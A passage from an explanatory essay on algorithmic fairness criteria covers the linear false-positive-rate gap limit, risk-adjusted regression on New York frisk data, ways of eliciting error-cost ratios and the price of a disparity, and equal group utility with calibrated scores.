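The change is less abrupt when risks vary within each group. Menghani and colleagues work out a case where risks are spread evenly from 41% to 61% in one group and from 39% to 59% in the other. The 50% threshold now gives FPRs of about 50% and 40%, and the smallest acceptable λ falls from 50 to about 5.

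### From error-rate balance to risk-adjusted regression

At λ = 0, no subgroup may have a higher FPR than the rest. A lower FPR is always acceptable for a single subgroup, but applying the limit to both a group and its complement requires their rates to be equal. As λ increases, differences in risk justify larger gaps. Once λ times the risk gap reaches 1, the limit has no effect, because no FPR gap can be larger than 100 percentage points. Menghani and colleagues say that for very large λ their criterion aligns closely with risk-adjusted regression, the test that Jung and colleagues proposed.

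Risk-adjusted regression checks whether people with the same risk receive the same treatment. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from everything on record before the decision, including race if it helps the prediction. The next step is to fit a model of the decisions themselves:

log-odds of D = 1 for person i = θ(group of i) + g(p_i).

The function g describes how decisions depend on risk, and θ is zero for a reference group. A positive θ for another group means that its members receive D = 1 more often than members of the reference group with the same risk. Risk is the only control variable because other controls can hide a disparity. In *Griggs*, comparing only employees with the same diploma status would have removed the disparity in dispute. The last step is to calculate how much the result could change if the decision-makers had seen information that isn't in the data.

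Jung and colleagues applied the test to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Yet an estimated 2.7% of the white people carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of being frisked as white people of equal risk. Controlling for the location of the stop reduced the odds ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black people at 2.0. The disparities remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. These frisks would fail the criterion of Menghani and colleagues at any λ, since the groups with the higher FPRs had the lower risks.

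Jung and colleagues note that their test assumes the value of a decision depends only on risk, although a weapon near a school may matter more than one elsewhere. They also note that a single θ can hide opposite disparities at different levels of risk. For example, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk.

Menghani and colleagues object that the groups at 51% and 49% pass this test despite their tiny difference in risk. They pass because no one in one group has the same risk as anyone in the other, so no equals are treated unequally. A defender of the test can answer that the threshold is at fault and group membership makes no difference, because any member of the 49% group whose risk rose to 51% would also get a high-risk label. The disagreement is about whether a group can have a complaint when the court has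 applied one standard to every individual. If it can't, the two groups' risks just happen to fall on either side of the threshold, and the sensible remedy is a less drastic response to a high-risk label.

Jung and colleagues' approach also aligns with large λ less closely than Menghani and colleagues suggest, because it compares people at the same risk, while Menghani and colleagues compare group averages. Suppose the court labelled all of group A high risk, including the 40 people at 20%, and left group B's labels unchanged. Group A's FPR would rise to 100%, and the 80-point gap would be acceptable at any λ of 10 or more. Risk-adjusted regression would detect that people at 20% receive different labels in the two groups. In the example of the two counties, the court treats people with the same risk alike and passes the regression test, but it fails the λ criterion however large λ is.

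### Which gain pays for the gap

Menghani and colleagues present their inequality as a requirement that the utility gain outweigh the penalty for the disparity. But the gain in their formula is what society would get by switching a person from D = 0 to D = 1, summed over all members of S with Y = 0, whatever label they actually receive. The classifier's recommendations therefore affect the penalty but not the gain. If the court labelled 18 of group A's non-reoffenders at 20% risk instead of the 18 at 70%, the FPR would still be 36% and the inequality would give the same result, but each label would lose 0.6 in expected utility instead of gaining 0.4.

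A direct comparison would weigh the penalty for the gap against the utility that society would lose by closing it. Suppose there are 100 people at 51% risk and 100 at 49%, with both error costs at 1. Labelling only the first group gains 2 in total, and labelling everyone or no one gains 0, so closing the gap loses 2. The first group has 49 people with Y = 0 and about 25 excess false positives, so the gap is worth having if c_Δ is below 2/25 = 0.08, twice the 0.04 that the derivation gives. For 100 people at 99% and 100 at 1%, closing the gap loses 98. The first group has only one person with Y = 0, so there is about one excess false positive, and the gap is worth having at any c_Δ up to about 99. The derivation puts the maximum at 1.96. The difference is so large because the derivation leaves out the 99 people in the first group who reoffend, and they provide all the benefit of labelling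 that group.

There is a good reason to leave them out. In the direct comparison, the fewer harmless people a group contains, the less their treatment counts, so a court could do almost anything to the one harmless person in the 99% group. The limit that Menghani and colleagues derive compares rates per person with Y = 0, so it does not weaken as such people become fewer. Labelling more people also can't increase an allowance that ignores the actual labels. These properties are sensible for a fairness criterion and are reasons to make the permitted gap proportional to risk, but they don't show that the utility the disparity produces outweighs the harm it does.

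### Why the limit is a straight line

The gain from labelling someone is linear in risk because expected utility is linear in probability. The charge is linear in the FPR gap because Menghani and colleagues assume, and say so, that the harm of a disparity is proportional to its size. Suppose that society instead charges c_q × n × (FPR(S) − FPR(all))², on the view that large disparities are disproportionately bad. Setting this against the same surplus gain gives a square-root limit:

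FPR(S) − FPR(all) ≤ √(κ × (p(S) − p̄)), with κ = (c_FP + c_FN) / c_q.

With κ = 1 and equal numbers of people with Y = 0 in the two groups, this permits a gap of 20 points between the groups at 51% and 49%, ten times what the linear limit permits at λ = 1. It permits any gap between the groups at 99% and 1%. A quadratic penalty is therefore light for small gaps but still rules out the disparity that Menghani and colleagues object to.

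The case for the linear penalty is that each extra false positive harms one more person by about the same amount, just as c_FP weights every false positive equally. The linear penalty also makes the limit independent of the subgroup's size, because 1 − s cancels in the last step of the derivation. It doesn't cancel with the quadratic penalty, so the permitted gap for the group at 51% would rise from 20 points to 45 if that group contained 90% of the people with Y = 0. Neither argument shows that harm to a group is linear. Someone who thinks a gap of 40 points marks a group as inferior in a way that a gap of 2 points does not has a reason to prefer the quadratic penalty. Either penalty is better than a fixed allowance of, say, 20 points for all groups, which Menghani and colleagues reject because it ignores how much the groups differ in risk.

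### Before and after the outcome

The most serious objection concerns the people whose gains the derivation adds up. They are in the calculation because they have Y = 0, but it values them as if Y were unknown. With both costs at 1, a high-risk label for a defendant at 70% risk counts as a gain of 0.4. But no one in this calculation reoffends. Labelling any of them is an error and has a gain of −c_FP, at 70% risk as much as at 20%. If every gain is −c_FP, the average is −c_FP too, every difference from it is zero, and the limit becomes

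FPR(S) − FPR(all) ≤ 0.

This is error-rate balance, whatever the costs are. The TPR version also reduces to error-rate balance, where every gain is c_FN once the outcome is known. The allowance for risk therefore comes entirely from treating a known outcome as unknown.

Other researchers treat the outcome as known throughout. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the FPR is the expected utility of people with Y = 0 when D = 1 counts as 1 and D = 0 counts as 0. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise derives equal FPRs by comparing groups' utility among people with Y = 0. Evaluating these people separately requires a moral reason. One reason, mentioned in a footnote to *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), is that people who reoffend and people who do not may deserve different treatment. On that view, a defendant who would not reoffend can complain that the court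 detained a harmless person, and his estimated risk doesn't weaken that complaint.

It is equally consistent to leave the outcome unknown throughout. The calculation must then include everyone, since no one can yet say who has Y = 0. The FPR becomes the share of the whole subgroup with D = 1, the average risk becomes the base rate, and the same steps lead to

P(D = 1 | S) − P(D = 1 | rest) ≤ λ × (b_S − b_rest).

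That is a relaxed form of statistical parity. In the court example, the shares are 60% and 40% and the base rates are 50% and 40%, so the tool again meets the condition only if λ is at least 2. This condition is a possible criterion, but it doesn't limit error rates.

The best defence Menghani and colleagues can give for mixing the two points of view is that they count the victims of error afterwards but judge whether the harm was justified using only what the court could have known when it decided. Suppose a doctor orders biopsies for patients with suspicious scans. No one can count the healthy patients who had a needless biopsy until the results arrive, but whether the doctor was right to order the biopsies depends on the risk visible in the scans. Similarly, a court can't use outcomes it doesn't yet have, and a reasonable detention doesn't become unreasonable because the defendant turns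 out, two years later, to have been harmless.

This defence supports taking risk into account, but it doesn't fully support the formula. An excuse based on what the court knew would have to cover everyone it judged, because the court couldn't distinguish people who would reoffend from others with the same risk. The natural measure would then be the difference in base rates, which the court had some means of estimating. The formula instead averages risk over people with Y = 0, which selects them by outcome a second time. With base rates on the right-hand side, the court's 16-point FPR gap would need a λ of only 1.6 to be within the limit, so for λ between 1.6 and 2, whether the gap is allowed depends on which measure is used.

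Others take the argument about foresight further and conclude that error rates are the wrong thing to limit. In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues criticize measures that sort people by what happened afterwards, and prefer to compare people by the risk they presented beforehand. Grossman and colleagues point out that the judge in their example can narrow the gap only by detaining some defendants at 10% risk or releasing some at 40%. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal FPRs are not a measure of fairness. Hellman (2020), whom Grossman and colleagues quote, takes the milder view that unequal error rates are a reason for caution and further investigation. Grossman and colleagues reject even that, because people without statistical training will struggle to interpret such a gap and the groups' risk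 distributions can be examined directly.

If what the judge could foresee fully excuses an error, the judge has wronged no one and the FPR gap needs no limit. If it doesn't excuse the error at all, the gap should be zero. The linear limit suits someone who thinks that a high prior risk partly excuses harming people who turn out to be harmless, and that the excuse grows in proportion to the risk. That position is coherent, but it doesn't follow from the error costs alone. Menghani and colleagues introduced it into the derivation when they chose whose gains to add up and how to value them.

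## Setting the costs of errors and the price of a gap

Anyone who applies the linear limit has to choose a value for λ. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by c_FP leaves two ratios to find:

λ = (1 + c_FN/c_FP) / (c_Δ/c_FP).

Courts, hospitals and banks have set the first ratio for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to fairness. People have much less experience setting the second, which compares the price of a gap with the cost of a false positive.

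### The cost ratio in practice

Richard Berk, an American statistician who builds forecasting tools for criminal justice agencies, asks officials how much worse one kind of error is than the other and weights the data to match. Philadelphia's probation and parole department chose 10 to 1 for his forecasts there, according to *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009). *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) treats missing a violent offender as 8 times as bad as the opposite error, a ratio it describes as consistent with many stakeholders' priorities. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), the officials responsible for arraignments provisionally chose 1 to 1. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) uses a ratio that favors the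 defendant, treating a wrong prediction that someone will miss a court date as twice as bad as the opposite error.

| Forecast | c_FN/c_FP | Break-even risk | λ if c_Δ = c_FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia probation | 10 | 9% | 11 |
| Violent crime after release | 8 | 11% | 9 |
| New arrest after arraignment | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Failure to appear in court | 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 |

Awkwardly, the last column implies that the worse an agency considers missing an offender to be, the larger the FPR gap it may impose. At λ = 11, a difference of about nine points in average risk justifies a gap of any size.

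*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) reports that stakeholders usually agree on a cost ratio quickly, though different groups might well choose different ratios. Agreement among officials is weak evidence of what defendants or victims would say. Agencies can also misapply the ratio. The 2009 comment on the Philadelphia forecasts objects that Berk and his co-authors aimed for ten false positives per false negative, which is a ratio of error counts, whereas a cost ratio of 10 to 1 means labelling anyone whose risk exceeds 1/11. The comment calculates that, at that cost ratio, labelling nobody would have cost substantially less than using the tool, which broke even only at 15 to 1.

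Medical researchers usually start from the threshold and let it imply the ratio. In decision-curve analysis, they choose a threshold risk p_t for treatment and calculate

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p_t/(1 − p_t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. One missed case then counts as much as (1 − p_t)/p_t false positives. For breast cancer samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert, which makes a missed cancer between 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Such ranges often come from the researchers' own judgement. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses 5% to 20% because those figures are above the usual bleeding rate and below the point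 where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

In a prostate cancer study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, raising the biopsy threshold from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 more significant cancers. About 15 of those biopsies would have been unnecessary, or about 2.5 for each missed cancer. A patient should therefore prefer the lower threshold only if they think a missed cancer is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

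A lender can calculate the ratio of its error costs from its accounts. In the earlier loan example, a default was five times as bad for the bank as a missed customer. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a stylized bank that maximizes profit by lending above a 55% chance of repayment, so for that bank a default is only 1.2 times as bad. These ratios count only the bank's profits. Including the applicants' utilities in the earlier example cut the ratio from 5 to 1.75.

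### The indifference question

To set the price of a gap, Menghani and colleagues suggest asking a policymaker to compare two systems, each applied to 100 non-reoffenders from group A and 100 from group B. System 1 has different FPRs in the two groups, while System 2 has the same FPR in both. The policymaker says how high System 2's FPR would have to be before they would prefer System 1.

Suppose System 1 has FPRs of 40% and 20%, and the policymaker answers 35%. System 1 makes 60 false positives, and group A has 10 more of them than the average rate of 30% would give it. System 2 makes 70. If the two are equally bad, the surcharge on 10 excess false positives equals the cost of 10 additional ones, so c_Δ/c_FP = 1. With equal error costs, λ is 2. In general, for rates z1 and z2 and an answer z3,

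c_Δ/c_FP = (4 × z3 − 2 × z1 − 2 × z2) / |z1 − z2|.

| Answer for 40% and 20% | c_Δ/c_FP | λ if c_FN/c_FP = 1 | λ if c_FN/c_FP = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.2 | 10 | 55 |
| 33% | 0.6 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 35% | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |

An answer above 40% would mean preferring a system that is worse for both groups only because it is equal. Someone who rejects such levelling down can't set c_Δ above twice c_FP, so with equal error costs their λ is at least 1. Strict error-rate balance (λ = 0) would require an infinite c_Δ, so its supporters have to defend it on grounds other than a trade-off against errors.

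The question gives no false negative rates. A policymaker who assumes that System 2 catches more reoffenders in return for its extra false positives will tolerate a higher FPR, which inflates the formula's estimate of how much they dislike the disparity. Stating that both systems miss the same number of reoffenders would fix this.

With several answers, Menghani and colleagues fit a straight line through the origin. If x is the FPR gap in each question and y is the increase in the average FPR that the person would accept to remove it, then

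c_Δ/c_FP = 4 × Σxy / Σx².

Suppose the policymaker also answers 45% for rates of 60% and 20%. The first answer has x = 20 and y = 5, for a ratio of 1, and the second has x = 40 and y = 5, for a ratio of 0.5. The regression gives 4 × 300/2,000 = 0.6, which is the average of the ratios weighted by the square of each gap. Menghani and colleagues say the weight is the gap itself, which doesn't match their formula. Wide gaps should get more weight because a one-point change in the answer changes the ratio less when the gap is wide. But if the ratio rises or falls steadily with the gap, that suggests the policymaker's dislike of disparities isn't linear, and the regression's single estimate wouldn't show that.

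### Learning the weights from comparisons

Many people find it easier to choose between two classifiers than to name a cost ratio. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, showed ten people pairs of cancer classifiers with different thresholds, each with its results for 100 patients. After every four comparisons, a computer discarded half of the remaining range of thresholds. The threshold where the search ended gave the person's cost ratio.

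All ten people knew that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none was fully confident about how much worse. Six judged it six or seven times as bad, and the others' ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31. The highest ratio is imprecise because the search stopped at a range of thresholds about 0.03 wide, which for ratios that high covers 20 to 63. In 15 further comparisons, the fitted ratios predicted at least 87% of choices for nine people and 73% for the tenth.

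That test had no fairness term. Two years earlier, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had worked out how to recover one. For two groups and a yes-or-no recommendation, they assume that a person minimizes

(1 − w) × (a1 × FPR + a2 × FNR) + w × (b1 × FPR gap + b2 × FNR gap),

where w is the weight on fairness. Their procedure finds the weights in three steps.

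1. Offer pairs of classifiers that treat both groups alike. The gaps are zero, so the choices depend only on a1 and a2.
2. Give everyone in one group the same label and vary the other group's error rates. It is then always clear which group has the higher rate, so the formula becomes linear and the same search works. Repeating this with the opposite label gives b1 and b2.
3. Label one group at random, give the other group higher error rates, and search for w.

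For two groups of equal size, c_Δ/c_FP is then 4 × w × b1 / ((1 − w) × a1).

Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and that the estimates stay close to the true weights if people make mistakes only between nearly equal options. In tests on simulated respondents, the procedure recovered the weights accurately. It would be harder for real respondents, because matching the precision of those simulations takes several hundred comparisons even in the simplest case, and the second step requires people to judge a court that labels an entire group high risk. If that revolts them, we might learn little from their choices about how they weigh a gap of ten points.

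*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to penalties that grow with the square of the gap, so it could test whether the penalty is linear instead of assuming it. The paper also gives a shorter version that finds only w when the other weights are known. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must be a weighted sum of their utilities. The utility of a gap need not be proportional to its size, so this argument doesn't determine the shape of the penalty.

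### What the public chooses

Large surveys give rough values for c_Δ. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of judges, bank managers or algorithms. Each option had a crime or default rate, an FPR for white people and an FPR for minorities. For loans, a false positive was a wrongful refusal. In the court scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point FPR gap about as much as cutting both FPRs by three points. This corresponds to answering 33% to the indifference question for rates of 40% and 20%, so c_Δ/c_FP is 0.6 and, with equal error costs, λ is 3.3.

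Respondents also gave more weight to minorities' FPR than to white people's, which the average does not show. The published coefficients imply an answer of about 34% if minorities have the 40% rate and 31% if white people do, corresponding to λ values of roughly 2.3 and 7. Menghani and colleagues' question doesn't specify which group is worse off, so respondents could give very different answers depending on which group they imagine.

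Respondents' stated priorities didn't match their choices. When asked directly about the court scenario, 26% named fairness as their top priority and 20% named low FPRs, but in their choices the FPRs mattered much more than the gap. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought was expected. Respondents had to work out the gap for themselves, but those who took longer or had a college degree gave it no more weight.

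Mourali and colleagues found much stronger support for parity. In their second study, 594 Americans chose between two loan algorithms. In one version, the first algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the second wrongly refused 15% of each but was less accurate overall. Under the fitted model, a typical respondent would give up about 12 percentage points of accuracy to close this gap. Among 100 men and 100 women, that means accepting 24 more errors to remove at most seven excess refusals of women. If all errors were equally bad, λ would be below 0.6.

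The two studies measure different trade-offs. In the loan study, the average rate of wrongful refusal stayed the same, so all the extra errors were bad loans. The survey described accuracy in terms of the bank's profits, which respondents may have cared little about. Respondents also read that the first algorithm could reproduce historical bias, and then saw the disparity stated explicitly. The low λ therefore probably reflects a low c_FN as well as a high c_Δ.

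Wording can also shift answers in the other direction. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), between 68% and 80% of participants put accuracy before avoiding bias, depending on the scenario. But the example of bias was a system that favored brunettes, and the only option with no bias gave "highly incorrect" results. Few people think of brunettes as an advantaged group, so these figures are a poor guide to the price of a racial gap.

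### Who should answer

Menghani and colleagues would put their question to a policymaker. A patient can reasonably set the cost ratio for a biopsy, since both errors harm the patient. But c_Δ is a cost to society, so nobody can determine it from their own interests. A bank has a reason to set it low, and a defendant from the group with more false positives has a reason to set it high.

A public survey is more representative, but members of the public disagree with each other. In the first and larger study by Mourali and colleagues, with 1,975 participants, the probability of choosing the algorithm with equal impact was 66% for Democrats and 33% for Republicans, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for white ones. Bansak and Paulson found more agreement on how the measures rank, although Republicans, unlike Democrats, gave the two groups' FPRs equal weight. Even if a majority puts a low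 price on gaps, that is a doubtful justification for imposing them on a minority, and Bansak and Paulson say that policymakers must still consider fairness on moral and legal grounds. An elected or otherwise accountable body seems the best choice to set the ratios, using surveys as evidence and publishing the ratios it chooses.

When several people answer, it is better to average their prices than their values of λ, because one person who barely minds gaps can dominate an average of λ. For example, if one person says 31% and another says 39%, their prices are 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1 and give λ = 2. Their values of λ are 10 and 1.1, which average 5.6.

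The same person may also answer differently next month. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that researchers typically ask each participant a moral question only once, which is reasonable only if answers are stable. Instability would be serious here, because changing an answer from 33% to 31% triples λ. Repeating the question on another day, with wider gaps and the groups reversed, would at least show how far to trust an answer.

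### Reporting a range

Instead of choosing λ, an analyst can report the values of λ at which a classifier passes. Menghani and colleagues do this for COMPAS. With a threshold of 45% for everyone, the FPR is 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for others, and the tool breaches the limit at any λ below 3.

To judge that figure, a policymaker can translate it back into an answer to the indifference question. A 45% threshold implies that c_FN is about 1.2 times c_FP, and λ = 3 then corresponds to an answer of just under 34%. Anyone who would accept a higher equal FPR than that to avoid rates of 40% and 20% should object to the single threshold. Bansak and Paulson's respondents would accept about 33% on average, which is below that value, and about 34% when minorities have the higher rate, which is above it. Both answers are so close to it that rounding in the survey's coefficients could reverse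 either comparison.

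## Equal expected utility between groups and the criteria it recovers

The linear limit of Menghani and colleagues depends on a weight for gaps between groups that few people can state with confidence. Requiring equal group utility avoids the need for this weight, because the classifier must give decision subjects the same average utility in every group.

### Group utility as a function of the error rates

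In a group with base rate b, a share b × TPR of the members have Y = 1 and receive D = 1, and a share b × FNR have Y = 1 and receive D = 0. The people with Y = 0 divide in the same way according to the FPR. Multiplying each share by its utility and collecting terms gives

group utility = b × w11 + (1 − b) × w00 − (b × c_FN × FNR + (1 − b) × c_FP × FPR).

The first two terms are the utility the group would have under perfect recommendations. The part in brackets is the average loss given earlier, but c_FP and c_FN now measure the utility that the decision subjects themselves lose from a false positive and a false negative.

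Requiring equal utility is equivalent to requiring equal loss if the base rates are equal or if w11 = w00. Otherwise the two requirements can differ greatly. Suppose that untreated diabetes lowers a patient's utility by 100, early treatment recovers 50 of that, and a blood test lowers it by 1. With perfect testing, diabetes and its testing lower average utility by 0.11 × 51 = 5.6 in a group with an 11% incidence, and by 4.6 in a group with a 9% incidence. The second group is better off because it has less diabetes. Giving every healthy person in that group a needless test would lower its average utility by only 0.9, which would help nobody and still leave the groups unequal. Comparing losses avoids this problem because it counts only the harm from the classifier's errors. *OmniFair* (2021), which presents a system for training classifiers under user-defined fairness constraints, gives equal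 average loss between racial groups of defendants as an example of such a constraint.

### Equal base rates: one gap can offset the other

If both groups have base rate b, the terms for perfect recommendations cancel, and equal utility requires

(1 − b) × c_FP × ΔFPR + b × c_FN × ΔFNR = 0,

where Δ is group A's rate minus group B's. On a graph with the two gaps as axes, this is a straight line through the origin that slopes downwards. Equalized odds is the origin itself. Everywhere else on the line, one group has the higher FPR and the other has the higher FNR.

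In the screening example, an unnecessary test lowers utility by 1 and a missed case lowers it by 49, which is the benefit of treatment minus the burden of the test. If 10% of each group has diabetes, the line of equal expected utility is 0.9 × ΔFPR + 4.9 × ΔFNR = 0. A group whose FPR is 27 points higher is as well off as the other group if its FNR is about five points lower. For the two counties with a base rate of 40%, East County's FPR is 20 points higher and its FNR is 45 points lower. These gaps offset each other if a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and at any lower ratio West County has the greater loss.

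Equal utility therefore depends on the ratio of the error costs, whereas the linear limit depends only on their sum. The line requires the two gaps to balance but does not limit either gap on its own.

### Unequal base rates: equal error rates give unequal losses

Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the classifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3 in both, which satisfies equalized odds. With both error costs at 1, the average losses are

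- first group: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20
- second group: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

The first group loses more because more of its members have Y = 1 and face the higher of the two error rates. Under equalized odds, the difference in loss is always

(b_A − b_B) × (c_FN × FNR − c_FP × FPR).

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if the two products in the second bracket are equal. In the example, a false positive would have to be exactly three times as bad as a false negative.

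Equalizing the losses here requires unequal error rates. One way is to lower the first group's FNR from 30% to 18%, if better information makes that possible. Without better information, the second group's FNR could be doubled to 60%. Someone who cares about average welfare in each group therefore has a reason to reject equalized odds, and any case for insisting on it must rest on something else.

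With both costs at 1, a group's average loss is its share of wrong recommendations, so equal loss means equal accuracy. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), on classifiers that detect which groups a post targets, presents a theorem that equal accuracy and equal error rates are compatible only if base rates are equal. The theorem omits the case where the FPR equals the FNR. By the formula above, a classifier with both at 10% is right 90% of the time in every group, whatever the base rates. In the paper's illustration, two groups have identical error rates, but accuracy is only 71% in the group that posts target less often, because more of the posts can produce false positives.

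### Equal costs with calibrated scores

A weighted sum of error rates is a weaker demand than equalized odds, so it might be compatible with calibration. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when it is. They apply the sum to risk scores, before anyone turns the scores into yes or no. Their generalized FPR is the average score of people with Y = 0, and their generalized FNR is the average of 1 minus the score among people with Y = 1. Each group's cost is

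cost = α × generalized FPR + β × generalized FNR,

where α and β are not negative, are not both zero, and may depend on the group's base rate. Setting α = (1 − b) × c_FP and β = b × c_FN gives the average loss.

Calibration ties the two generalized rates together, because b × generalized FNR must equal (1 − b) × generalized FPR. In the court example, group A's rates are 0.38 and 0.38, and group B's are 0.30 and 0.45. Substituting this relation into the average loss gives a simple result:

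average loss = (c_FP + c_FN) × average of p × (1 − p).

For calibrated scores, the groups have equal losses when their members' risks are equally uncertain on average, regardless of the ratio of the two error costs. With both costs at 1, the loss is 0.38 in group A and 0.36 in group B.

Pleiss and colleagues assume that the worse-served group already has the best available scores. The only remaining way to equalize costs is to make the other group's scores worse. Their algorithm does so by choosing some members of that group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. The share of people to choose is

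The ratio is (cost of group A − cost of group B) / (cost of group B if everyone in it had the base rate as their score − cost of group B).

For the court, this is (0.38 − 0.36) / (0.48 − 0.36), or one in six. About 17 people in group B would receive a score of 40% instead of their own, so at a threshold of 50% the court would label all of them low risk, including seven it would otherwise have labeled high risk. Group B's FPR would fall from 20% to 17% and its FNR would rise from 30% to 42%, so both gaps with group A would widen. Equalizing only the generalized FPR would require replacing the scores of 80% of group B.

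Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated solution has lower costs, given the original scores, and they found this result troubling. The procedure helps no one in the worse-served group, and it withholds information about randomly chosen people in the other group. They also proved that calibrated scores can't satisfy two different equal-cost constraints when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

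In their experiments, whether a generalized error rate could be equalized between groups depended on the data. With census records used to predict income, they equalized the generalized FNR between women and men, but the gap in the generalized FPR grew. With COMPAS scores, they could not equalize the generalized FPR between white and Black defendants, because even giving every white defendant the white group's base rate as a score would not have raised their generalized FPR to the level for Black defendants. They recommend better data or more informative features for the group with the higher costs, which would reduce the disparity without harming anyone.

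In the one favorable case, Pleiss and colleagues predicted heart conditions from the records of 906 adults. They counted a missed condition as three times as bad as a false alarm and compared middle-aged adults with seniors. The two groups' weighted error rates were already almost equal, so the algorithm had little to change. They point out, however, that the two groups would still experience different types of errors.

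### When one group bears all the false positives

Two groups can have equal expected loss even when their errors are of entirely different types. Menghani and colleagues give an example with groups at 51% and 49% risk. With a 50% threshold and a cost of 1 for each type of error, both groups have an average loss of 0.49, but the first group's loss comes entirely from false positives and the second's entirely from false negatives. Their groups at 99% and 1% risk also have equal losses, of 0.01 each, so equal loss cannot distinguish the disparity that Menghani and colleagues find intolerable from the one they might accept.

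*Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) says that requiring both error rates to be equal is meant to prevent such trades, but that the requirement may be too strict where the two errors are similarly harmful to society. Similar harm is a reason to allow trades only when the same people can suffer either error. In diabetes screening, a patient can reasonably accept more risk of one error in exchange for less risk of the other. In court the errors harm different people, so a harmless defendant in jail can fairly object to an average that counts the release of reoffenders in his group as compensation for him.

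### Four choices behind a fairness criterion

One can avoid such trades by comparing only people who have the same claim to a good result. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) builds a general framework on this idea, in which the user makes four choices.

1. The utility matrix gives the decision subject's utility for each combination of recommendation and outcome.
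2. The relevant groups are the social groups to compare, such as women and men. Membership should plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the outcome or the prediction, which excludes arbitrary groupings.
3. The claim differentiator, J, is the feature that makes people's claims equal or unequal. It can be the outcome, the recommendation or something else such as need. If there is none, everyone has the same claim.
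4. The pattern of justice is the rule for a just distribution. Equality is one such pattern, and the next section deals with others, such as doing the best for the worst-off group.

With equality as the pattern, the criterion is

E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B),

where E(U | J = j, A) is the average utility of the members of group A who have the value j. The user can require this for every value of J or only for some. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) has a similar structure, but treats the fourth choice as the utility function of a regulator who judges a policy by the inequality between groups' utilities.

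Baumann and colleagues worked out which choices lead to the familiar fairness criteria. In every row below, the relevant utilities must be the same in both groups.

| People compared | Condition on the utilities | Equal utility is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | w11 = w10, w01 = w00, and w11 ≠ w01 | Statistical parity |
| People with Y = 1 | w11 ≠ w01 | Equal opportunity |
| People with Y = 0 | w10 ≠ w00 | Equal FPR |
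| People with Y = 1, and separately people with Y = 0 | w11 ≠ w01 and w10 ≠ w00 | Equalized odds |
| People with D = 1 | w11 ≠ w10 | Predictive parity |
| People with D = 0 | w01 ≠ w00 | Equal false omission rate |
| People with D = 1, and separately people with D = 0 | w11 ≠ w10 and w01 ≠ w00 | Sufficiency |

The false omission rate is the share of people with D = 0 who have Y = 1. Sufficiency combines predictive parity with an equal false omission rate.

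### Proofs for statistical parity and equal opportunity

For statistical parity, the recommendation has the same utility whatever the outcome. Call the utility of D = 1 u1 and the utility of D = 0 u0. A person's utility is then u0 + (u1 − u0) × D, and the average in group A is

u0 + (u1 − u0) × P(D = 1 | A).

Group B's average has the same form. If we set the two averages equal, subtract u0 from both sides and divide by u1 − u0, which is not zero, we get P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

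For equal opportunity, only people with Y = 1 count. Such a person has utility w11 with D = 1 and w01 with D = 0, which is w01 + (w11 − w01) × D. The average in group A is

w01 + (w11 − w01) × TPR(A).

Setting this equal to group B's average and cancelling in the same way gives TPR(A) = TPR(B). The same proof with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1 gives FPR(A) = FPR(B), and the two equalities together are equalized odds. For predictive parity, the average utility of people with D = 1 is w10 + (w11 − w10) × PPV, so equal utility requires equal PPV.

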